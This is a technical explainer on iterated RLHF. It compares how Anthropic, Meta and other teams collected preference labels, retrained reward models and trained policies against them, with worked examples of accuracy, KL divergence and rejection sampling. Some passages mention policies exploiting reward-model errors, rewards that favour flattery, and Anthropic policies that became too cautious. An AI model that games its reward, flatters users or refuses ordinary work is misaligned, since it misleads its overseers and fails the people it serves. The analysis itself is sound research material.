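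In the book project, the choice of prompts also affected how long each label took. A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 to compare two summaries of it. Making three comparisons per passage instead of one cuts the average time per comparison from 4 minutes to about 2.3. But three comparisons among three summaries usually amount to a single ranking, which has six possible outcomes, compared with eight for three unrelated choices, so each label carries slightly less information. The labels also cover fewer passages, which is why Meta said it asked for only one pair at a time.

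Nie and colleagues had a supply of prompts that the earlier projects lacked, because real users were chatting with their characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. There were far too many conversations to label. The team removed those that failed its privacy and safety checks, grouped the rest by similarity and thinned out the near-duplicates. It then adjusted the mix so that at least 10% of the samples were the first turn of a conversation and no character accounted for more than 3% of conversations. Other adjustments covered language, region, conversation length and what the user seemed to want.

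Annotators worked in two formats. In the static format, which shows what users actually say, they read a finished conversation from users or internal testers and judged the last reply. In the interactive format, they chatted with a character themselves and judged each reply as it came, which let them look for weaknesses on purpose. Besides choosing between replies, they could rewrite a bad one, and they flagged replies that refused a reasonable request or repeated a stock phrase. In a separate task, they gently tested whether a character would stick to its description, and wrote their own reply if both of the model's replies failed.

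### When the two responses are nearly tied

As Llama 2-Chat improved, Meta's annotators found it harder to choose between responses. They rated each preference on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Over the 14 batches, the share of ratings in the lowest category rose sharply and the share in the highest fell. *Llama 2* attributes this to better models, which meant people increasingly had to pick between two good responses.

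Better responses probably explain part of the increase in ties. But a tie shows only that two responses are about equally good, and two bad responses can also tie. The responses also grew longer, Meta took on many new annotators, and RLHF made the answers to factual prompts more alike. Any of these changes could increase the number of ties, so the trend alone can't measure progress.

Anthropic's comparisons also seem to have become harder in later stages. Bai and colleagues tested their final preference model on held-out comparisons from each stage. It predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time for the first stage (the distilled model), 70% for rejection sampling and 67% for the online stage. The online stage had the fewest comparisons to learn from, which might explain its low figure, but rejection sampling had more helpfulness comparisons than the first stage and its figure was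 still lower.

People also find it hard to compare two outputs from the same policy. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a Reddit user. When both summaries came from the same PPO policy, sampled at a high temperature, they agreed only about 65% of the time. This is awkward for iterated training, because in its simplest version people compare two samples from the latest policy.

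A reward model learns less from each label, on average, when people are almost evenly split between the two responses. Suppose the model gives each response a 50% chance of being better. Every label then pushes the score gap by 0.5 towards the preferred response. If people prefer response A 80% of the time, the average push is 0.30 towards A. If they prefer it 55% of the time, nearly all the pushes cancel out, and the average is 0.05.

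A majority vote of five people would identify the better response about 94% of the time in the first case, but it would take about 245 people to do as well in the second. A reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so no single pair needs 245 labels, but the model still needs far more labels to learn a slight preference than a strong one. Consistent with this, *Llama 2* reports that its helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices correctly when annotators had called one response significantly better, and 54.7% (guessing would get 50%) when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure.

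If two responses are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the reward model scores higher, and the Llama 2 team argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most. This argument is sound for any single response but weaker over many rounds, because once the obvious faults are gone, the remaining improvements are likely to be small, and those are the hardest to learn.

Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences, but Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, even though those labels improved it less than confident ones did. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the others didn't help either.

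Another option is to have several people compare each pair. In the summarisation project, taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually paid for one label per pair, since the same money could buy labels for three different pairs.

An experiment by Nie and colleagues supports that choice for training, but not for testing. They had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs and another on a single randomly chosen label for every pair. On unanimous test pairs, the two models scored 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for a model without this training. Single labels therefore worked as well for training, with a third as many labels per pair. But when the team tested the models on single labels, the scores ranged only from 58.9% to 60.2%, and the model without this training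 scored 59.0%. Anyone using that test would have concluded that the training had almost no effect. As near-ties become more common, a team that tests its reward models on single labels may miss real improvements.

The other remedy is to show people pairs that differ more. Pairing responses from different models does this, and harder prompts may also help. Nie and colleagues report that a model's responses to the same prompt vary more in score when the prompt is difficult. If so, ties would probably have risen even more if Meta's curriculum had used easier prompts.

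### Weekly, monthly and unstated schedules

Meta's annotators delivered a batch of Llama 2 comparisons every week. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons, the seventh had 84,388 and the fourteenth had 249,356. All fourteen together had 1,418,091. The batches grew because Meta kept adding annotators and the existing ones became faster, and the last four contain 55% of the data. Like the other teams here, Meta trained its reward models on old and new labels together, so the larger late batches gave recent models a greater share of the training data without any reweighting.

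Meta trained five RLHF versions, or about one for every three batches of comparisons. *Llama 2* treats the order of these steps as more important than their dates, since the team wanted fresh comparisons on the latest version before training the next.

Anthropic updated its models about once a week for about five weeks, with an average of roughly 4,400 new comparisons per update. Meta collected about 280,000 for each RLHF version. The gap is less extreme than it looks, because Anthropic already had 96,000 helpfulness comparisons from its first two stages.

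CharacterFlywheel ran more slowly and for longer. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions from January 2024, seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight after. They write in the introduction that the work continued until September 2025, but their results cover the period to April 2025. April fits better with their conclusion, which describes 15 cycles over 15 months, and would mean about one version a month. Four batches of labels from late 2024 are dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December, with gaps of 25, 31 and 41 days.

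Nie and colleagues also ran a seven-day test on randomly chosen users for each new model they deployed. A team that waits for a test like this before starting the next round needs at least a week per round, even if labelling is instant.

The reward model goes out of date because the policy changes, not because a week or a month has passed. One long training run can change a policy more than several short ones. None of these projects can show whether its interval was a good choice, because each followed a single schedule and changed many other things along the way. Asghari and colleagues could compare schedules directly only because they used a simulated judge.

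The people comparing responses can also change between rounds. Anthropic began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the early data. It kept the workers whose conversations were most sophisticated and varied, and didn't select for agreement with other people's choices. The researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The group changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its work probably improved. They note that better labels might therefore account for some of the apparent benefit of newer models in the online stage.

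Stiennon and colleagues checked for such changes by including, in most batches, some comparisons between summaries from the same supervised model and those written by Reddit users. Neither side of this comparison changed, so any shift in preference would have had to come from the labellers. The preference stayed roughly constant. They also trained labellers beforehand and gave them 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, which made it possible to see who disagreed with whom. Nie and colleagues instead kept their guidelines as consistent as they could from batch to batch, and credit this with preventing conflicts between old and new labels.

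The table sets out the schedules side by side. For Anthropic, it covers only the online stage.

| Project | Interval | Rounds | Comparisons per round | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Not given | 4 successive datasets | 5,231 to 31,124 | Trained contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge |
| Book summaries, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Not given | "Many", with no number | Not given (about 100,000 comparisons and written examples in all) | Trained contractors, many from the Reddit project |
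| Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues | About a week | About 5 | About 4,400 on average | Crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| Llama 2-Chat, *Llama 2* | A week between batches | 14 batches, 5 RLHF versions | 5,561 to 249,356 per batch | Annotators from outside platforms |
| CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues | About a month | 15 versions | Not given | Trained annotators, including vendors' staff |

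## Retraining the reward model on old and new comparisons

To use new comparisons, a team can either continue training its existing reward model or take a model that hasn't been trained on any comparisons and train it on all those collected so far. Bai and colleagues took the second approach in every iteration, and they say they didn't try updating a single preference model.

Anthropic pretrained its preference models on text, then on comparisons assembled from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally trained them on crowdworkers' choices. New labels affect only the last phase, so the researchers presumably repeated only that phase when they started again.

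One reason to retrain the reward model from scratch is to avoid overfitting. Anthropic trained its models on each comparison only once. Meta did the same for Llama 2, after finding in early experiments that longer training could cause overfitting. If a team keeps updating one model and includes the old comparisons each time, then after five weekly updates the model has trained on the first week's comparisons five times. The team could use only the new comparisons each week, but then the model may lose some of what it learned earlier. Retraining from scratch avoids both problems but takes more computation. Doing so after each of Meta's 14 batches would mean processing 6.6 million comparisons, 4.7 times as many as the annotators made.

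Continuing to train the existing reward model makes more sense when updates are small and frequent. Asghari and colleagues update their reward model incrementally as new preference labels arrive, and need far fewer labels than RLHF on a static dataset. But their algorithm also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative comparisons, so the result doesn't show that incremental updating is better by itself.

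Teams also differ over which model to start from. Meta started Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. According to *Llama 2*, a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. For Llama 3, Meta started from the pretrained model instead (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

### Mixing old and new labels

The simplest way to combine batches is to pool them and weight every comparison equally. In Anthropic's final helpfulness data, 37% of the comparisons came from the first model, 44% from rejection sampling and 19% from the online stage, so the oldest comparisons had about twice the influence of the newest.

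The online comparisons added little as extra volume. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of preference models trained on helpfulness data, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

If these are natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about one percentage point, and going from 96,000 to 118,000 comparisons adds 0.3 points. If the new labels helped more than that, it was because they covered responses missing from the old data.

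Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests why dropping the old data would be dangerous. Anthropic trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and models trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on helpfulness. This makes sense because the better reply to an ordinary request usually complies with it, while the better reply to a red-teamer often refuses. Anthropic's online stage contained no red-teaming, so a preference model trained only on those newest labels would probably have scored the more harmful reply higher most of the time.

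Including even a modest share of each kind of data avoided the worst of this, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Bai and colleagues also tried giving harmlessness comparisons more weight, since they had fewer of them. A weight of two or three gave better average accuracy than equal weights. A weight of ten lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 points for the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 points for the 52-billion-parameter model.

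Mixing comparisons from different sources doesn't by itself seem to harm a reward model. When Anthropic added OpenAI's summarisation comparisons to its own, large preference models trained on the mix did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone. Nie and colleagues' reward model favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi, so they collected extra comparisons to correct this.

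*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses simulation to compare keeping old data with dropping it. MetaRM, a method from Dou and colleagues, reuses the old comparisons without collecting any new ones.

1. Take several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Temporarily shift the reward model's parameters in the direction that spreads out its scores for those responses.
3. At the shifted parameters, work out the correction that the old comparisons call for.
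4. Apply that correction to the original parameters.

The method in effect gives more weight to the old comparisons that best help the reward model distinguish between new responses. Human judges compared the resulting policies with the supervised model that training started from. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the policy won 44% of comparisons after one round, 69% after three and 65% after four, and many of the remaining comparisons were ties. On summaries, its win rate peaked at 77% in the fourth round and fell to 69% in the fifth.

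The policies also beat ordinary PPO, but Dou and colleagues used their best round for that test, so some of the advantage may come from extra training. A more basic limitation is that spreading out the scores of two new responses doesn't teach the reward model which one should score higher. That requires a label on those responses or similar ones.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Anthropic trained one preference model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat because it expected a single model to perform poorly on goals that sometimes conflict.

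Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from its safety comparisons and open datasets. It trained its safety reward model on all its safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, because safety alone doesn't show which is better.

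The open datasets contained about 1.5 million comparisons, roughly two thirds of them from StackExchange. Meta used them at first because it had few labels of its own, then kept them because they did no visible harm. This is slightly surprising, since the reward model had to judge Llama 2-Chat's responses and almost none of this text resembled them. *Llama 2* suggests that the variety might help the reward model generalise and make it harder for the policy to exploit. Anthropic's experience lends this some support, because its preference models, trained only on text from language models, badly misjudged an answer written by a person.

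On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of annotators' choices and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model led by only 64.5% to 62.8%. Its lead was larger when annotators had called one response significantly better. In those cases it was wrong 5.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model. These figures support using a separate safety model, though they don't include a comparison with a single model trained evenly on both goals.

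### Using the strength of a preference

Meta's annotators had also recorded how much better the preferred response was. The standard loss ignores this, so Meta added a margin, m, that grew with the strength of the preference:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner) + m))

If the reward model already scores the winner one point higher, the loss without a margin is 0.31 and the correction to the score gap is 0.27. A margin of 3 raises the loss to 2.13 and the correction to 0.88, so training keeps pushing the scores apart long after it would have slowed down under the ordinary loss.

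Meta tried two sets of margins. From the strongest preference to the weakest, the small set was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the helpfulness model's accuracy in percent.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
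| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Average accuracy rose by at most half a percentage point, which is close to what chance could produce. Meta's test set had at most 14,000 comparisons. If two reward models disagreed on a tenth of them, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.27 points. The gain on clear preferences is larger, and it looks more believable because the gain grew as the preferences became clearer.

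The margin also moved the scores towards the extremes, and they began to form two clusters, more so with the large margin. *Llama 2* notes that PPO can be sensitive to such changes. One reason is that the best policy under a KL penalty depends on the score divided by the penalty coefficient β, so doubling every score gap has the same effect as halving β. A team that adds a margin may therefore unintentionally let its policy move further from the reference model.

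Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less once there was more data. Lambert writes that using the strength of preferences hasn't become standard, and that most developers record only which response won. Llama 3's annotators sometimes gave more information by editing the winning response to improve it. The edited version ranked above the original winner, which ranked above the loser. Meta also removed pairs whose responses were too similar.

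### Why lower accuracy can come with better responses

Anthropic's final preference model predicted 74% of held-out choices about the first model's responses, 70% for rejection sampling and 67% for the online stage. Bai and colleagues concluded from this decline that better responses are harder to tell apart, and took it as an encouraging sign for online training.

They could be right, because accuracy depends on the pairs as well as the model. Even a reward model that predicts exactly what share of people prefer each response can't match a random person's choice more often than people agree with the majority.

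Suppose this perfect model scores 74% on pairs of random responses whose quality follows a normal distribution. If people then compare only responses that are each the best of 16, the differences in quality shrink to a little over half their former size, because all the responses are now good. The perfect model's accuracy falls to about 65%. The effect should be smaller in real rejection sampling, which selects by an imperfect score.

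A fall in accuracy alone isn't evidence of better responses, though, because two bad responses can be just as hard to tell apart. Bai and colleagues had other evidence of improvement, since their final preference model gave the online responses the highest scores and the first model's responses the lowest. But those scores come from the same model whose accuracy is in question, so human comparisons of the policies are a better test.

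A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test data. Llama 2's helpfulness model correctly predicted 63.2% of choices in Meta's own helpfulness data, 72.0% in Anthropic's and 80.0% in a Stanford dataset. Meta built the model to judge Llama 2-Chat, so the higher score on Stanford's data probably doesn't mean the model was better suited to that data.

The way a team builds its test set can also hide changes over time. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, which was 18% of the first batch and 0.4% of the last. If the test average counts each comparison equally, the last four batches make up 29% of it, though they contain 55% of all the data. The average therefore reflects the whole project more than the latest policy.

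Average accuracy can also understate an important improvement. Meta added a term to the safety model's loss to help it separate safe from unsafe responses. Average accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that the model caught at a fixed score threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

A team can check whether retraining has helped by testing the old and new reward models on the same comparisons. Nie and colleagues did this for four successive reward models.

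### CharacterFlywheel's four reward models

Each row of the table is a reward model trained on all the data up to and including the late 2024 batch it is named after. Each column is a batch used for testing. Each cell gives the model's accuracy in percent, first on static chats and then on interactive ones.

| Reward model | September test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
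| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September reward model does well on its own static batch and poorly on every later one. It is barely better than chance on interactive chats from later months. Adding a new batch to the training data raises accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points for static chats and by 12 to 14 for interactive ones.

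The reward models also perform about as well on older batches after retraining. The December model scores 74.2% on September's static chats, slightly better than the September model did. The largest drop in the table is two points, on October's interactive chats. Nie and colleagues describe this as an absence of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data wipes out earlier learning. However, the old comparisons were still in the training data, so forgetting was unlikely. The result shows that one reward model can fit all four batches, but not that old data could safely be left out.

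New data didn't improve accuracy on old batches much either. Three more batches raised the static September figure by only 1.7 points. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

A reward model always has to score responses from a policy newer than its newest labels. The December model's 74.2% is for responses that people had already compared. Once a new policy starts training against that model, the figures for unseen batches are more relevant, and for static chats they range from 55.5% to 61.9%. These figures may be too low for early in training, when the new policy's responses are still much like the old one's.

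A pooled test would have hidden much of the problem. The September model scored 65.2% on all the static data up to December, but its average over the four batches in the table is only 60.8%. The pooled test must therefore give extra weight to September's data or include older data, on which the September model does better.

### What changed between the batches

The September model's score drops to 57.2% on the October batch and is still 57.5% on the December one. If gradual changes in the policy were the main cause, the score should have kept falling. Each batch seems to have been new in some way of its own, so the table probably doesn't measure how quickly a changing policy makes a reward model useless. The dates are still consistent with an effect from policy changes, since Meta released a new version of the chat model between 12 and 34 days before each batch's date.

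The prompts are one possible explanation, because each batch drew on recent conversations. The product also changed. From 30 September, characters could send images without being asked. Nie and colleagues write that their questions for annotators changed over time to cover new features and failures. The version released in November used too many emojis, so they also adjusted the guidelines for later versions, which may have affected the December batch.

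New annotators could have a similar effect, especially on interactive chats, where they write the user's messages as well as judge the replies. Nie and colleagues suggest that these chats are harder or more changeable because they are live. Labels for these chats may also be noisier, since even the newest reward model reaches only 66.9% accuracy on its own batch.

Alternatively, the reward models may have learned a shortcut. Some comparisons included a reply that a model had rewritten according to experts' instructions. If annotators usually preferred the rewritten replies, a reward model could score well by recognising their style. New rewriting instructions the next month would make that cue useless, and training on the new batch would restore the score. The team filtered pairs by length and emoji count, but this would catch only the most obvious such cues. A similar problem would arise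 if conversations by the same annotator ended up in both the training and test data.

The team's experiment with three annotators per pair gives another reason to be cautious about the large gains in the table. In that experiment, training on newly labelled user conversations raised accuracy by only about four points, even on pairs where all three annotators agreed. The gain may have been smaller because the reward models were trained on only a subset of the data. Still, if new labels mainly taught the models what users like, one might expect the gain to be closer to those in the table.

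As the last section noted, this gain almost vanished when the team tested on single labels, partly because that test also included pairs that divided annotators. If the reward model without this training did no better than chance on those pairs, its scores on the two tests imply that annotators were unanimous on slightly over half of all pairs. A four-point gain on the unanimous pairs would then add only about two points to the score on the full test, before any random error.

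Nie and colleagues also trained a reward model on all three labels for every pair, including the contradictory ones. On unanimous pairs, it did no better than the model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair. The choice of labels also made little difference to the joint model, which reads both responses together. It scored 67.1% without the training and between 72.1% and 72.9% with it, depending on the labels. The researchers caution that they measured how engaging a reply is, which is a matter of taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

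To find out why its reward model goes out of date, a team could change one thing at a time. It could have this month's annotators judge last month's response pairs, or have last month's policy answer this month's prompts.

New batches didn't reduce accuracy on old ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to stable guidelines. If annotators had preferred replies with emojis in September and disliked them in December, a reward model trained on both sets of labels would have seen similar pairs with contradictory labels. It should then have been less accurate on at least one batch, but the table shows no such drop.

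But a reward model might fit labels made under contradictory guidelines by learning to recognise where each comparison came from. Bai and colleagues suspect that their preference models did something similar with helpfulness and harmlessness, first classifying the conversation and then scoring the reply accordingly. A reward model that could distinguish September's chats from December's, perhaps by their images or popular characters, could fit both sets of labels even if the guidelines had changed, but it would then have no reliable rule for scoring January's chats.

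## Training a new policy against the updated reward model

Anthropic and both Meta teams started each round's policy training from an early model, not from the policy they had just shown people. Anthropic used its context-distilled model, which had supplied the responses for the first comparisons. Meta used its base model for each version of Llama 2-Chat, and Nie and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B. Earlier rounds therefore influenced a new policy through the reward model and the training data, but not through parameters carried over from the previous policy.

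### Anthropic's PPO runs

Bai and colleagues made prompts for PPO by deleting the two responses from each of their comparisons, which left the conversation up to that point. The static dataset gave them 137,000 prompts, and they had a large language model write 369,000 more, showing it about ten good human-written messages as examples. Policies learned about equally fast from either kind, so the researchers combined them for variety.

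A prompt could contain several turns, but the policy generated only the next reply, of up to 128 tokens, and the preference model scored that reply. A clarifying question that would have improved the conversation two turns later received a high reward only if the preference model already scored such questions highly.

In the online rounds, PPO made four passes over each batch of responses before the policy generated new ones. Earlier runs had used one or two passes, and more passes usually made training more stable. After the first pass, the policy has changed from the one that generated the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when it was generated. At Anthropic's setting, PPO stops raising a well-scoring token's probability once this ratio reaches 1.2, and stops lowering a poorly scoring token's probability once it reaches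 0.8.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, started at 1% of the pretraining rate and halved every 100,000 samples.

The KL penalty did very little. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the KL divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely reached 0.1 points of reward. A reward difference of 0.1 changes a predicted win rate from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues say the penalty might be unnecessary. The small updates, limited training length and fresh start each round probably did more to keep the policy near its starting point. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts much like stopping training early.

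Bai and colleagues also checked how much the policy had learned from the preference model. For each held-out comparison, they recorded whether the policy gave the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the other response. The policy ranked the preferred response first less often than the preference model's scores did, which they took as a possible sign that their training could improve.

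### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of PPO training in all their runs, a policy's gain in preference model score was roughly proportional to the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. Doubling the gain therefore required about four times the KL divergence. Small models were harder to keep stable.

Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability, and one scores a point higher than the other. Moving 5 percentage points of probability to the better response raises the average score by 0.05 and produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Moving 10 percentage points doubles the gain to 0.10 but quadruples the KL divergence to 0.020 nats.

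KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, before the policy has moved, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. The starting model hasn't been trained to score well, so its score isn't at a peak and grows in proportion to the change. Plotted against the square root of KL divergence, the score therefore rises in a straight line while changes are small. Bai and colleagues infer that most of RLHF training makes only small changes in this sense. They also conjecture that in the straight-line region, RLHF may be selecting among things the model can already do rather than teaching it new skills.

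For larger changes, suppose that the scores of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best policy at a given KL divergence then gains

gain in score = σ √(2 · KL)

Selecting the best of 16 responses achieves a reward gain of 1.77σ, close to the maximum of 1.92σ for its KL divergence of about 1.8 nats.

Bai and colleagues guessed that the straight line might be an upper limit on reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that a limit of this form holds if the initial policy's scores have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning extreme scores are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a similar limit for the true reward. The sub-Gaussian condition rules out heavy-tailed errors, so a score that rises well above the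 expected line could be a sign that the policy has found such an error.

The relation also implies diminishing returns within a round. A policy that moves 100 nats from its starting point gets half of its gain in reward model score in the first 25. The last 75 nats may account for much less than half of the real improvement, because in Gao and colleagues' simulations true quality fell further and further below the straight line. This is a reason to stop, collect new comparisons and train again.

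KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not how useful the change is. Bai and colleagues roughly estimated that their online models did about as well as the best of 64 samples from the context-distilled model, or better. They put the KL divergence of best-of-64 sampling at log 64, or 4.2 nats, while the fuller formula that Stiennon and colleagues used gives 3.2. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that even the fuller formula can give too high a figure. If a model has only two equally likely responses to a prompt, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples you draw. The summarisation project's PPO policies had much higher KL divergences than any of these figures.

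### Repeated rejection sampling in Llama 2

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with rejection sampling alone until RLHF-V4. After that, it fine-tuned the model on the selected responses, ran PPO on the result, and then sampled again for the next version.

Rejection sampling draws many responses per prompt from a fixed policy, while PPO keeps updating the policy as it samples. *Llama 2* notes that this difference shrinks when a team repeats rejection sampling over several versions. Suppose, as an idealised case, that fine-tuning taught a policy to write exactly like its best-of-16 winners. Each response from the new policy would then be as good as the best of 16 from the old one, so the best of 16 new responses would match the best of 256 old ones. A third round would match the best of 4,096 from the original policy, with only 48 responses drawn per prompt across all three rounds.

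In practice, fine-tuning doesn't perfectly reproduce the highest-scoring responses. Repeated selection also compounds the reward model's mistakes, just as picking the best of thousands of responses at once would. Updating the reward model between rounds should help, because the new one may penalize flaws that the old one rewarded.

Each new version of Llama 2-Chat started again from the base model, but it could still improve on the last because it learned from selected responses by earlier versions. Through V3, these responses came only from the version immediately before. After V3 lost some skills, such as rhyming, Meta added the best responses from all earlier versions.

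Meta also had to keep adjusting the sampling temperature, because RLHF had made the responses more alike and choosing among similar responses gains little. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 makes a token that was ten times as likely as another only about six times as likely. When Meta drew 10 to 100 responses from an RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat, the top response's reward-model score was highest at a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3. Some of that benefit could come from unusual text that the reward model overrated.

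Meta used only the 70-billion-parameter model to generate responses for rejection sampling, then fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the selected responses. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The smaller models could learn from better answers than they would have written. But because this stage didn't sample the smaller models' own responses, it couldn't select directly against their typical mistakes. *Llama 2* leaves the effects of distillation to future work.

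After adding PPO, Meta ran it for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 responses in total. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so a full run took about 18 to 37 hours. Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

### One reward from two reward models

PPO needs a single reward for each response, but Meta had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It combined their scores, which ran from 0 to 1, with a simple rule:

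- if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or the safety score was below 0.15, use the safety score;
- otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Meta tagged risky prompts so that the safety score would apply to them whatever the response.

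The rule prevents a high helpfulness score from making up for a very low safety score, but it also makes the reward jump suddenly. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.90 for helpfulness. If its safety score is 0.14, its reward is 0.14, but if its safety score rises to 0.16, its reward becomes 0.90 and doesn't increase with further gains in safety.

Meta then converted the combined score back to an unbounded scale and "whitened" it, which usually means rescaling the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Llama 2* says this made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. A KL divergence of 100 nats would therefore subtract one standard deviation of reward at the two smaller sizes and half of one at the two larger sizes.

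Whitening also keeps the penalty equally strong from round to round, even if a new reward model's scores vary more than the last one's.

Anthropic used one preference model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it adjusted the balance between them by changing the mix of prompts in reinforcement learning. When its policies became too cautious, it increased the share of helpfulness prompts.

### CharacterFlywheel's stages

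For each new version, Nie and colleagues rebuilt their rejection-sampling set from recent conversations. For each prompt, they picked the most suitable model from a pool of candidates, drew several responses, and kept the highest-scoring one, dropping the prompt if no response passed a threshold. The pool included 405-billion-parameter models that they developed alongside the 70B ones but didn't deploy, so they, too, trained a smaller model partly on a larger one's responses.

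Supervised fine-tuning combined this set with safety data, examples of image generation and search, examples aimed at particular failures, and Llama 3.1's own fine-tuning data. Nie and colleagues then ran a short DPO stage on a small set of comparisons to patch urgent safety and style problems. The Llama 3.1 data in both stages helped preserve general abilities, so that they could use reinforcement learning mainly to make the characters engaging.

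In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy wrote only the next reply in fixed conversation histories, mostly taken from recent traffic. The team first used online DPO, which pairs the policy's new responses and trains it to favour the one the reward model scores higher. It later switched to a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If online DPO pairs the best with the worst, it trains the policy only to favour the first over the last. GRPO subtracts the average of 1.0 from each score, so it strongly encourages the first response, strongly discourages the last, and has little effect on the middle two.

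The team trained one model with each method, from the same checkpoint and on the same data, and compared them in an A/B test. The GRPO model had 1.52% higher engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly users engaged, than the online DPO model. This is a relative increase, so if people had been active on 50% of days with online DPO, the figure would have been about 50.8% with GRPO. Nie and colleagues think GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the responses.

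The team doesn't give a confidence interval for this result. In their tests of new versions after the public launch, the 95% intervals for breadth ranged from about ±0.4 to ±2.4 percentage points. An advantage of 1.52% would be clear with the narrowest of those intervals but could easily be chance with the widest. The team says several other design choices can matter more than which of these algorithms is used.

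When choosing which prompts to train on, Nie and colleagues drew several responses to each prompt and favoured prompts whose scores varied most, because they had found low average scores a poor guide to difficulty. If four responses score −2.1, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9, the average is low, but the scores are so close that the policy has little to learn from the differences. Scores of −0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.2 have a higher average, but they show that the policy sometimes answers much better than at other times, and it can learn to give the better answers more often.

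The reward model's bias against long conversations matters less when prompts are chosen by variance, because lowering every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the variance. This method also suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of identical scores. But if the policy answers a prompt badly in the same way every time, the scores barely vary and the method skips the prompt. High variance could also mean that the reward model is erratic on that prompt. Nie and colleagues don't report a separate test of choosing by variance, and elsewhere in their paper they describe selecting prompts by low scores or high variance.

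The team used its predictions of user behaviour only to help rank responses in rejection sampling, not in reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, and rarely gave one to an early clarifying question. Rewarding a policy for predicted thumbs-up would therefore encourage flattery and discourage questions. In rejection sampling, flawed predictions can at worst favour a poor response that some model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy towards whatever the predictions overrate.

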